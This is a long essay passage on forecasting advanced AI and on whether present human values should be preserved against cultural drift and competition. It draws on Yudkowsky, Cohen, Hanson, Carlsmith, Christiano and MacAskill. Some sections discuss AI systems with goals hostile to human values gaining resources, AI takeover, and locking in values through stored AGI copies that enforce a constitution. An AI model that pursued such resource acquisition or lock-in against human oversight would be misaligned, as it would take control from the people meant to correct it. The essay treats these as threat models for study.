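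Lem's forecasts about machine intelligence are harder to score because he didn't date them. His black-box approach has held up well. His belief that trial and error had nearly reached its limit looks wrong, because AI developers still learn what works largely by training models and testing them.

People can foresee that machines will acquire an ability and still be wrong about the date by decades. *Chess and Informatics* recounts that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. He won the bet with a score of 4.5 to 1.5, although in the same year a computer won a game against a master for the first time. The researchers were still right about where computer chess was heading, as the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov nineteen years after Levy won the bet.

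The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, show how unstable such dates can be even a year or two ahead. In December 2025 the group published a new model that made its dates about four years later. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for AI that can take over software development and July 2034 for superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's own central date for automated software development earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said that better methods and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

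Less than three months later they changed their minds again. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

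The revisions are not a fault in themselves, since a forecaster should change dates when the evidence changes. The surprise in November is stronger evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the same speed-up a 40 per cent chance, someone who had trusted the two models equally should now favour the rival by ten to one. But METR's estimate of the speed-up is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace and sixteen months away at 3 times, even if progress didn't accelerate any further. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about small differences in acceleration in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and advises people to prepare for both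 a very fast 2027 and a slower one.

Most of these forecasts are about when machines will reach some level of ability. They offer very little evidence on how well people can predict what such machines will do, or what anyone will value centuries from now. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that looked more than a hundred years ahead, so nobody can check how accurate people are at that distance. He mentions the founders of family fortunes as a possible exception, since they may predict better than chance how their investments will affect heirs many generations later. Even they are probably better at predicting that their heirs will be rich than what those heirs will want to do with the money.

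## Whether present human values are worth preserving

The founder of a family fortune might know what her heirs will want and still ask whether it matters if they want something different from her. Humanity as a whole faces the same question, and we can't answer it by forecasting or by measuring fitness.

### What "present human values" means

"Present human values" can mean at least three things. It can mean *current opinions*, such as what people in 2026 think about marriage, privacy or eating meat. It can mean *deeper dispositions* that people in very different societies share, such as curiosity, affection for children and dislike of pain. Or it can mean *reflective values*, which are what people would endorse if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

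Aristotle, for example, believed that some people were slaves by nature. Preserving the opinions of his day would have meant preserving slavery. Preserving the dispositions he shared with his slaves, such as the wish for friendship, would have been compatible with either keeping or abolishing it. If good arguments would have changed his mind, preserving his reflective values would have meant abolishing slavery against his stated wishes.

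Few people who want to preserve human values want to preserve every current opinion, since some are probably wrong. People's dispositions to value certain things are a better candidate for preservation. *Complexity of value* quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love and the just distribution of goods. Most people would probably keep nearly everything on the list and argue about the ranking. The values people would hold after reflection allow for moral progress, but they are harder to identify because two careful people may reach different conclusions depending on where they start and which arguments they hear first.

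It is also unclear how general a value has to be. The game designer Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and Katja Grace, an AI researcher. Hanson imagined someone who could accept losing a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop if they still liked music, and perhaps losing music if they still enjoyed something difficult that allowed for skill and expression. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. That is a fair answer for people who know what they value, but Hanson doubts that people do. He thinks most of us can't tell whether we want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money.

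Preserving the things people value is different from preserving their values. An automated museum could maintain every violin on Earth for a million years after the last person who cared about music had died. If people instead lost every instrument and score, they might still love music as much as before and start again. Preserving values is usually the better way to have valuable things in the long run, because people who love music can make more of it, though some losses, such as an extinct whale species or a dead friend, can't be replaced.

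### Fragile value

Yudkowsky makes the boldest case for preservation in *Value is Fragile*, claiming that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human morals in detail. He says the system must also inherit "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

Yudkowsky supports this with three imaginary minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. The second enjoys the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but does not care whether it has really done so, and it spends eternity having these feelings without making any discoveries or having any friends. The third does not value conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy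 them. He admits that he doesn't know whether this third kind of mind is possible. "A single blow and all value shatters", he writes, though he thinks this is true of only some losses.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not find endless repetition pointless, because any learner has reason to explore only until it has found a good enough option. A diner who wanted only the tastiest meal would try every restaurant in town and then always eat at the best one. Humans also desire novelty for its own sake, but evolution happened to produce that desire, and a mind without it would have no motive to acquire it.

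Yudkowsky would welcome an unfamiliar future, even a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose aims he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a future will come about only if someone who values variety and wonder works to create it. People who say the future should go its own way tend to imagine strange worlds they would admire, and rarely a universe full of paperclips. He takes this as a sign that they are still using their own values to choose what they imagine.

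How much value a world loses when it lacks one component depends on how the components combine. *On the fragility of values* offers a toy model in which a world is worth the lowest score among a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. A planner has 100 units of effort to distribute, and each component scores one point per unit. The best plan gives one unit to each component, which makes the world worth 1. A planner who forgets autonomy divides the 100 units equally among the other 99 components. Their scores rise by about 1 per cent, but autonomy scores 0, so the world is worth 0. If worth were instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, forgetting autonomy would lower the total only from 100 to 99.5.

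The toy model also supports a more hopeful conclusion, that values are fragile while someone is specifying them but fairly robust afterwards. Suppose a planner gives 98 per cent of the weight to the flawed measure and 2 per cent to the correct one. Funding autonomy in full lowers the flawed measure by about 1 per cent and raises the correct one from 0 to 1, so the planner funds it. Even in the harshest version of the model, a value needs some weight to survive, but a very small amount can be enough.

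A world without consciousness would probably have no value. Boredom is less clearly essential, because someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would welcome an eternity of the best possible experience. A world without beauty would be poorer but hardly worthless. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires only a few essential components, but his argument gives little support for preserving the rest.

It also doesn't support preserving current opinions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger from AI, told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy that ran on the values of China in 2000 BC. Those people would have disagreed with him about a great deal, but they presumably got bored, loved their friends and were conscious.

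Winning an evolutionary competition does not show that the winner deserved to win, as Bostrom illustrates with a plague that kills mammals. If it did, the argument for preserving human values would matter less. The same point applies to human values, many of which people hold because selection favoured them in earlier conditions, and that origin does not give them merit either. Yudkowsky accepts this origin but argues that any standard for improving on human values would itself have to come from human minds. This defence is circular, but anyone who claims that the successors' values would be better also needs a standard.

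### Keeping what already exists

Yudkowsky's argument concerns kinds of value, so it gives no reason to keep one statue if a slightly finer one could replace it. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could take their place. He thought that someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a marginally better one treats the original as a mere container for beauty. He also thought that people can value something, such as an old family table, for its special relation to them, and that some things should be accepted as given instead of shaped to suit us.

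The bias is not absolute. Bader (2013), in his review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection of Cohen's essays, expresses it as a rule. If x exists and y could replace it, the replacement is justified only when

y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y stand for the intrinsic value of each thing and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x has because it is the particular thing it is. With x at 100 and Δ(x) at 20, a replacement has to be worth more than 120.

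This leads to odd results when there are several steps. Suppose y is worth 115, z is worth 125, and every existing thing gets a bonus of 20. Someone who has x should replace it with z but not with y. If he mistakenly chooses y, he should then keep it, because with its bonus y is worth 135, more than z. As Bader says, the mistake no longer needs correcting once he has made it. Applied to whole cultures, Cohen's rule would give people in every century a reason to keep what they had, including the results of earlier mistakes, and our successors could use it as well as we can.

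Bader also asks how to value existing things that are bad. If they get an extra penalty of 5, a practice worth −10 counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −13 looks like an improvement. Once adopted, the new practice counts as −18, so replacing it with one worth −16 looks like another improvement. Each replacement seems justified, but the practices get steadily worse. Cohen did not say whether existing bad things should get such a penalty. The question matters because people who want to preserve human values have to decide what to do about cruelty and spite.

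*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) gives further counterexamples to Cohen's principle. Nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. And if All Souls College in Oxford became a Christian rock label that still had some value, the principle would provide a reason to keep the label but none to restore the college. Nebel also considers Samuel Scheffler's rival account, on which people have reason to preserve the valuable things that they value. Valuing something requires attachment, and nobody can be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. Nebel instead proposes limiting the bias towards existing valuable things to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, because our reason for preserving them is concern for their good.

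These accounts have different implications for the far future. On Scheffler's, living people have a reason to protect what they love, but their descendants won't have that reason if they don't love the same things. Nebel's protects people and perhaps animals, so it counts strongly against killing the present generation but has little bearing on whether its great-grandchildren should care about opera. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on the pain of losing things that have become part of our lives. On that view, a change slow enough for each generation to grow up with its own attachments might cause no such pain.

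Someone who wants as much value as possible may not need Cohen's principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that such a person can count historical significance as a source of value. This would explain many of Cohen's cases, since no one can make a new statue with a 2,000-year history. But whether the extra value comes from history or from existence, it is limited. It could be reason enough to prefer one of two futures of roughly equal worth, and would count for very little if the other were a hundred times better.

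### Descendants who were never going to resemble us

Hanson has argued for more than a decade that people's fears about AI also apply to their human descendants. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he took a warning that machines with superior abilities might destroy what we value and replaced "machines" with "descendants" to show that the warning depended little on being about machines.

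He gave a fuller version in April 2023 in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. It has three assumptions:

1. Culture can make people care about very different things.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

It follows that our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds advanced AI. Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If it grew fifty times faster, it would double in under four months, and a decade would bring as much change as 500 years at the present rate. Within their lifetimes, people would be outnumbered by more powerful newcomers who did not share their values. Hanson concedes that these newcomers might not respect the property of the people already there.

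He adds that earlier generations would have voted against most of the coming changes if they had understood them, and he thinks their ignorance contributed a good deal to progress. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), his Quillette essay from the same month, attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly to a fear of change that grows because people know so little about future AI.

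To show how large past changes were, he lists what ancient people would dislike about us. We have abandoned their gods, and we neglect our ancestors, talk back to our elders and put romance above duty to family. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old attitudes served a purpose. People worshipped Apollo partly in exchange for benefits, and someone who learned that the benefits came from elsewhere might give up Apollo without much regret. He thought most ancient people would immediately approve of our longer lives and, after reflection, accept many of our moral views.

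Grace and Hanson cannot consult an ancient Greek to settle this, but their dispute concerns opinions more than dispositions. People in all past cultures had much the same kind of brain, so faster change might move people through the range of human cultures more quickly without taking them outside it. Grace suggested that AI is different because it could have any values at all. Hanson expects AI systems to stay closer to us than that, because companies will train them to fit into human jobs and human company, much as parents and schools train children. He thinks they will end up caring about human disputes as sincerely as people do.

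Hanson also considers it unfair to control what descendants become. If the engineers of 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like, the result would probably have been bad. He worries most that a civilisation afraid of losing control over distant colonies will stop its members from settling other stars, and then slowly decay at home. Given the choice, he would accept very strange descendants who filled a million galaxies.

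### What the Greeks would say on reflection

In a January 2024 essay, Carlsmith replies that fearing what is different is not always prejudice. If a neighbour differs from you by enjoying murder, it is reasonable to want him kept away from power. People who worry about AI are mostly willing to care about conscious machines and don't mind that they are made of silicon. He also finds Hanson's optimism about AI values poorly supported. Training a system to do a job does not guarantee it will have the values of the people who used to do it, and laws that protect people may stop working once AI systems have most of the physical power.

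Carlsmith takes the historical part of the argument more seriously. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like themselves. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered, but we couldn't judge from their gratitude whether we had done well.

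His own test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they hadn't made our values more Greek. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Past change would then be reassuring, because people who understood it would endorse it.

Hanson can't easily use this reassurance, since he thinks argument has had little to do with how values change. In summarizing his position, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* infers that even if AI were as well aligned as people are, values would still drift, only faster. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we follow their example by leaving the future alone, we should expect to be horrified by our successors. Carlsmith says this gives anyone who cares about the future's value a reason to exert more control over it. He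 remains uneasy about this conclusion, because controlling what future people care about looks like playing God. But he argues that such control needn't involve brainwashing anyone, because influencing which people will exist is different from altering the minds of people who already do.

The distinction between change that people would endorse and mere replacement is probably the best answer to Hanson, but it is hard to apply. A town may lose its taste for opera because people heard other music and preferred it, or because someone closed the opera house and a generation grew up without it, and the townspeople may be equally content in both cases. Hanson suggests that people repelled by a description of a strange future might come to approve of it if they had time to adapt. They might, but people might also adapt to an addiction. Their approval counts for something only if they would have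 accepted beforehand the process that produced it, and people disagree about which processes are acceptable.

Replacement can also mean that people die, not only that their values change. Most human cultures changed as children grew up differently from their parents, who usually lived to see the change. One reader objected to Hanson that a scenario in which every human being dies is surely different. Hanson replies that anyone who sharply distinguishes the two must be very confident that fast-changing human descendants wouldn't kill their elders. A reader of Carlsmith's essay offers a better argument for Hanson's side: AI systems may have no more reason to unite against people than clever people have to unite against everyone else. If so, future conflicts might have both people and machines on each side. But this doesn't settle the question about values, because the present generation's values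 may die with it even if it dies peacefully in old age.

### Hanson's second thoughts

Hanson's list of essays, *My Culture Posts*, begins with "Beware Cultural Drift", from April 2024. He uses *cultural drift* to mean change that selection no longer keeps in line with what helps a culture survive. There were once hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. He thinks the peasant cultures have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then largely into one world culture led by its elites. Selection therefore has few cultures to act on, and peace and wealth keep even badly adapted ones alive. Activists also push for changes that have little to do with survival. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of drift.

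By January 2025, Robin Hanson had written a post called "Fear Change", less than two years after he traced the fear of AI to a fear of change. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a darker post, in which he writes that he has lost trust in something he had deeply loved, and "I can't stay loyal to my culture". In The Trajectory's interview *Robin Hanson*, he warned that the present world order will probably collapse and that a better-adapted successor will replace it. He now wants to save some cherished parts of present culture, such as open intellectual inquiry, from being discarded.

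Critics of the cultural drift diagnosis argue that selection may be working by imitation, since countries copy one another's successful policies without any culture having to die first. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* questions the forecast that high-fertility groups such as the Amish will dominate within two centuries, because growing groups also change and some might rediscover liberal values.

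Much of Hanson's later worry about drift is consistent with his earlier views. In 2023 his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances, and he has since concluded that present culture is not adapted to its own. In both periods he judged cultures by whether they could survive, and only his view of the facts changed. Someone who does not care about adaptation can ask why a culture's failure to adapt should matter. A man who wants no children, for example, has not made an error merely because he will leave no descendants. Hanson's best answer would be that whatever else people value will be lost if the people who value it disappear.

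Hanson's wish to save open inquiry is harder to reconcile with his earlier view. If the successor culture were better adapted without open inquiry, the standard of adaptation would give no reason to keep it. Hanson wants it to survive because he cherishes it, which is the reason Grace gave him in 2023 for preserving things in general. He can still avoid contradiction by distinguishing handing a value down from forcing others to keep it. Parents who teach their children to love books are trying to preserve a value, but the children can still give up reading. Hanson compared descendants to children in this way when he spoke to Grace. But he can no longer say that attachment to present values is just fear of the future, because he has that attachment himself.

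### Judging what nobody understands

All these arguments assume that people can judge, at least partly, how good a later world would be. *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (Holm, 2016) considers beings who have evolved from humans but are no longer human, and concludes that it is close to impossible to assess whether such a future is ethically desirable. *How Human Will Posthumans Be?* (Kurzweil Library, 2014) describes a book in which David Roden takes a similar view. He argues that the debate about enhanced people projects a human face onto an empty screen, because we are not posthuman and so can't anticipate what posthumans will be like.

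Some people infer from this that resistance has no basis. Their argument needs three premises:

1. People have grounds to resist a future only if they can judge it to be worse than the alternatives.
2. They can judge a future only if they understand it.
3. They can't understand a future that far more intelligent minds have made.

If these claims are true, people have no grounds to resist a posthuman future, but transhumanists, who want to bring one about, have no grounds to welcome it either. The argument favours letting it happen only if doing nothing needs no justification.

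Others draw the opposite lesson, that ignorance is a reason to keep options open. They need different premises:

1. Nobody yet knows whether the future in question would be good.
2. People can find out more if they wait.
3. Entering that future is irreversible, whereas waiting is not.
4. What people could learn is worth more than the delay would cost.

Suppose the present world is worth 100 and the new one is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of 100, the same as staying put. If people first find out which world they would get, they can go ahead only when it is the good one, which raises the expected value to 150. If their investigation is right only three times in four, the expected value is 125. If they can never learn anything relevant, waiting gains them nothing, and any harm from the delay leaves them worse off.

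The case for keeping options open is therefore strong when a future is only unforeseeable or unexplained, and weakest when nobody could ever tell whether it was good. Waiting can also close options, because a civilisation that delays for ten thousand years might die out or lose the will to leave home, as Hanson fears. People could try to learn by becoming posthuman, but this would be irreversible unless a few could try it first and change back.

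### The forager and the empty world

A forager from 10,000 years ago who had to judge the world of 2026 would not understand mortgages, elections or antibiotics, and could not have foreseen them. But he would know what it is to bury a child, and would see at once that few parents here have to. He might be appalled that adults obey a manager all day and live far from their relatives. He might also find some of our pleasures familiar. Hanson thinks wealth has let people return to forager habits in their private lives, including travel and art, while they behave like extreme farmers at work. The forager could therefore judge much of this world before he understood how it works, and more of it with a patient teacher, so the second premise of the argument against resistance is false in his case.

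The first premise also fails, or at least it would have been a bad guide for the foragers. They could see, without knowing about 2026, that the farmers in the next valley were hungrier and sicker than they were, as Assadi describes. That was a good reason to refuse to farm. It would also have been a reason to prevent everything that farming eventually led to, and many people alive today would count that as a great loss. But we are not impartial judges, because we exist as a result of farming.

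Keeping options open would have done little for the foragers. The argument for it has two premises, that people can learn more before they decide and that delay does little harm, and both were false for the foragers. Nobody could have learned how farming would turn out without thousands of years of it, and neighbouring farmers were taking the land in the meantime. The premise about learning is more plausible for people deciding about AI, because they can test systems and study the results within months.

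Bostrom describes a rich future society of machines, none of them conscious. Its science might be far beyond human understanding, and a human visitor might not be able to say what any of its institutions were for. She would still know that nobody there enjoyed anything. If only conscious beings can benefit from wealth, that fact is enough to judge the society, and learning more about its institutions would not change her verdict. Someone who thinks knowledge or beauty is valuable even with no one to appreciate it would disagree, but because he has a different view about value, not because he understands the machines better.

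It is hard to know whether such a world would lack conscious beings. Hanson told Grace that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. He hoped that customers would pay a little extra, perhaps 5 per cent, for machines that had experiences. Grace thought that many people might prefer a cook or a chauffeur that had none. The market therefore gives little assurance that machines will be conscious, and waiting for a test of consciousness achieves nothing if one is never found.

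People could still insure against the worst case. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each is worth 1 if human beings use it. If machines use it, it is worth 10 if they are conscious and nothing if they are not, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Giving the machines everything has an expected value of 500, with a 50 per cent chance of a worthless universe. If people keep one unit for themselves, the expected value falls only to 496, and the universe is certain to contain something of value. This is a reason to preserve human beings even if they are no better than their successors, because we are surer that human beings are conscious. The insurance works only if somebody can keep the one unit out of the machines' reach for as long as the doubt lasts.

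## What preserving values would take, and what it would cost

If unrestrained competition would erode present values that are worth keeping, Bostrom sees only two solutions. People could prevent agents without these values from arising, or change the conditions of competition so that agents that hold them do well. Other writers hope that good values could win in open competition, or that AI could preserve them.

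### Keeping rivals from arising

Copying errors are the easiest kind of unwanted change to prevent. An uploaded mind could compare each copy with the original before running it. Engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would stop the machines from working.

New kinds of agent can also arise without copying errors. Minds that exchange modules may behave in ways nobody could predict from the modules themselves, and there are too many combinations to test. A hundred approved modules yield 161,700 combinations of three. People also change as they grow up, learn, enhance their abilities or meet persuasive ideas. A government might have to ban experimentation and enhancement to prevent such changes, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

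Even a ban would come too late, because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could and happily give up leisure to get ahead. Their copies would eventually dominate, and Bostrom sees no way to remove such people from the population that is both practical and ethical. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values. As a safeguard for individuals, he suggests that an upload could copy itself before altering its own mind and authorise the copy to reverse the alteration if it turned out badly.

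### Changing what is fit

The other solution is to change the laws that partly determine fitness. The crudest method is to ban outsourcing mental functions, but in Bostrom's scenario outsourcing is the most efficient way to do a lot of useful work. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic agents, who are conscious and still enjoy art and play. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most productive. The rules need only restrain agents that threaten to displace eudaemonic agents.

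The tax could be small. In the earlier example, the players' wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and the strivers' by 5 per cent. Suppose each group starts with half of all wealth. If a government takes just under 0.5 per cent of the strivers' wealth each year and gives it to the players, both groups' wealth grows at 4.5 per cent and their shares stay equal.

The difficulty is competition from other countries. A neighbouring country that was equally rich at the start, consisted entirely of strivers and had no such tax would grow at 5 per cent. It would be twice as rich as the country with the tax after 145 years, and almost 120 times as rich after 1,000 years. The tax stops selection between people but not between countries. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might drop its policy long before another overtook it. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because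 it has no outside competitors.

A singleton could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, since it could still step in if one went wrong. Enforcing its laws across interstellar distances would be harder. Bostrom suggests giving every colonising machine a basic desire to obey those laws and to pass that desire on, or postponing settlement until the singleton can reliably build machines that way.

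Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include stable alliances and even self-enforcing moral codes, so two of Assadi's three conditions, a world government and strong coordination between states, could both count. The third, a strong defensive advantage, is an exception to the claim that only a singleton could preserve values. If nobody could conquer the country with the tax, it could keep its policy and its way of life however rich its neighbour became, though it might still lose the race for unclaimed resources.

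Bostrom's argument also depends on how often people switch between playing and striving. He notes that if players or their children sometimes become strivers, an equal flow has to go the other way to offset this. A large enough flow towards playing could replace much of the tax. If 0.5 per cent of the strivers' wealth passes each year to heirs who would rather be players, the players end up with just over half of all wealth even without a tax. At 0.1 per cent, they end up with about a tenth. Human families have often produced such heirs, but digital strivers could avoid having any by copying themselves exactly.

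### Keeping values by competing

Taxes and bans are necessary only if good values are a handicap in competition. According to the *strategy-stealing assumption*, good values need not be a handicap, because agents who hold them can copy any competitor's strategy. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a machine whose goal is to fill it with paperclips can gather energy, build defences and make alliances in the same way. They differ only in how they eventually use the resources.

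The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning method, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method herself. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to AI systems that don't share human goals. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the far future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one and gain about as much influence. He makes this assumption for the sake of argument, to help assess plans for safe AI.

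In the comments, Wei Dai suggests that researchers treat the assumption as a goal and work on whatever might make it true. He doubts that people can copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. They could ask an AI for help, but an AI that defers to its owner may also act on the owner's mistakes. Christiano replies that the owner can give a very general instruction, such as "acquire resources and leave me in control of them", and let the AI work out the details. This answers much of the objection about subtlety, if the AI understands what remaining in control means. He also worries that people may hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

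Impatience would do limited damage if people indulged it only once. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and machines with other goals own the rest. If people immediately spend half their wealth on themselves, and then invest as well as the machines do, their share falls to 82 per cent and stays there. The players' share, by contrast, kept shrinking because they spent more than the strivers every year.

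### When good values lose by their content

Carlsmith discussed the assumption in his July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what they value. He is confident that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, because machines will do almost every job more efficiently. But human values could still compete if machines worked to promote them. Each person might have an AI agent that traded, fought if necessary, and handed over its gains. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, but uses it to ask whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if human weakness and the difficulty of giving AI the right goals no longer mattered.

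Some competition leaves everyone worse off. Two powers may each spend 30 per cent of their income on weapons only because the other does, when both would be just as safe at 5 per cent. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such races, since everyone wants them to end and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce. He is more worried about values that lose because of their content, since the winners then have no reason to agree to a change.

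His hardest case is what he calls *locusts*, imaginary agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A machine that wants paperclips needs galaxies as raw material, so it would agree not to waste them in a race. A locust would burn each galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Suppose a civilisation travels at 90 per cent of the speed of light towards a galaxy a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a locust that is 1 per cent faster gets there 11 million years earlier. A locust might still accept a border if war would leave it with less to consume, but no bargain would stop it burning everything on its own side.

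One reader of the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, because distances are enormous and whoever settles a place first can protect it with few resources. He infers that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. His estimate of the loss is probably too low, because the extra 1 per cent of speed matters even more if the first to arrive can keep a galaxy for ever.

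Carlsmith gives several other ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail:

- A rival may be willing to lie, steal and break promises when good agents are not.
- The most competitive strategy may involve tyranny or widespread suffering, so that good agents would defeat their own purpose by copying it.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as biological human beings.
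- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Agents who don't stop to reflect may act faster, even if they would regret their actions on reflection.
- Agents who don't mind value drift save the cost of preventing it.

Carlsmith concedes that he can pick whichever rival suits his argument. Almost any value system would be at a disadvantage against some possible competitor, but that only matters if the competitor exists. A bad agent might also be held back by scruples or by fragile possessions it has to protect. Locusts are still a worry even if nobody builds them, because competition could produce them gradually. Most agents want resources for some further purpose, and those that come to enjoy growth for its own sake have less reason to stop growing.

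To deal with locusts, he considers banning people from creating them, or limiting reproduction, military power, technological progress and the settlement of space. He finds these remedies frightening, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. They would also require great foresight, since selection can operate within governments and alliances as well as between them. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

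### Waiting until it is safe

Agents who care about music and friendship could try to avoid the conflict by working as hard as their rivals while competition lasts and spending their wealth on what they love once they are safe. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012. They might become safe if defence gained a lasting advantage over attack, or in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

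The usual reply is that waiting works only if whoever eventually does the spending still has the original values. An agent who cares about this has to check each successor's values before handing over power, while a rival content with any powerful successor can skip the check. Suppose each redesign doubles an AI's abilities and takes careful builders twelve months but careless ones eleven. After 11 years the careless builders' AI is twice as capable as the careful builders' AI, and after 55 years it is 32 times as capable.

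Carelessness also has the drawback that a careless lineage can drift back into caring, because successors who differ greatly from their makers may not share their indifference. Selection would therefore probably favour some concern for keeping one's values, though less than the maximum. The outcome also depends on how long the redesigning continues. If nothing important were left to invent after 11 years, the patient side would be behind by a factor of two but would fall no further behind.

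Patience may also change the agents who practise it. A family that has lived frugally for a thousand years so that it could enjoy life later might no longer know how to enjoy it.

### Value lock-in

*Value lock-in* is when one set of values governs the future for a very long time. According to *what is lock in*, Jess Riedel defined it in 2021 as the existence of an AI singleton whose values don't change. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a broader definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, where AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the work people can. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. By this definition, several powers could lock in the future together.

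In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out their account of how AI could do this. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
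3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they have kept their goals.

The copies make accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction per century, and the owner replaces any losses at the end of each century. Over a million years, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten thousand trillion. The main danger would be a single event, such as a war, that destroyed them all.

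The reloading matters more, because it stops small errors from accumulating. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent risk per generation left the original goals an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty generations. If the stored original catches 99 out of 100 failures, and the builders try again each time it does, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. But the original would have to understand successors much more capable than itself and apply the constitution to cases its authors never imagined. MacAskill compares the method to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, and Madison might have no settled view on a question such as the rights of uploaded minds.

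MacAskill describes other ways values could persist. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army and the police with copies of himself. A ruler who could design the next generation would not need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, and social pressure might lead moderate people to do the same with their opinions.

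Short-lived power could also become permanent, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Whether its power becomes permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of ruling forever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually.

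MacAskill uses these mechanisms to answer the worry, which Tarsney shares, that later generations soon undo changes in values. Much of the past turnover in values came from death, invention and conquest, and all three could stop. The variance in how valuable the future might be is a measure of how open it is. MacAskill expects this variance to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

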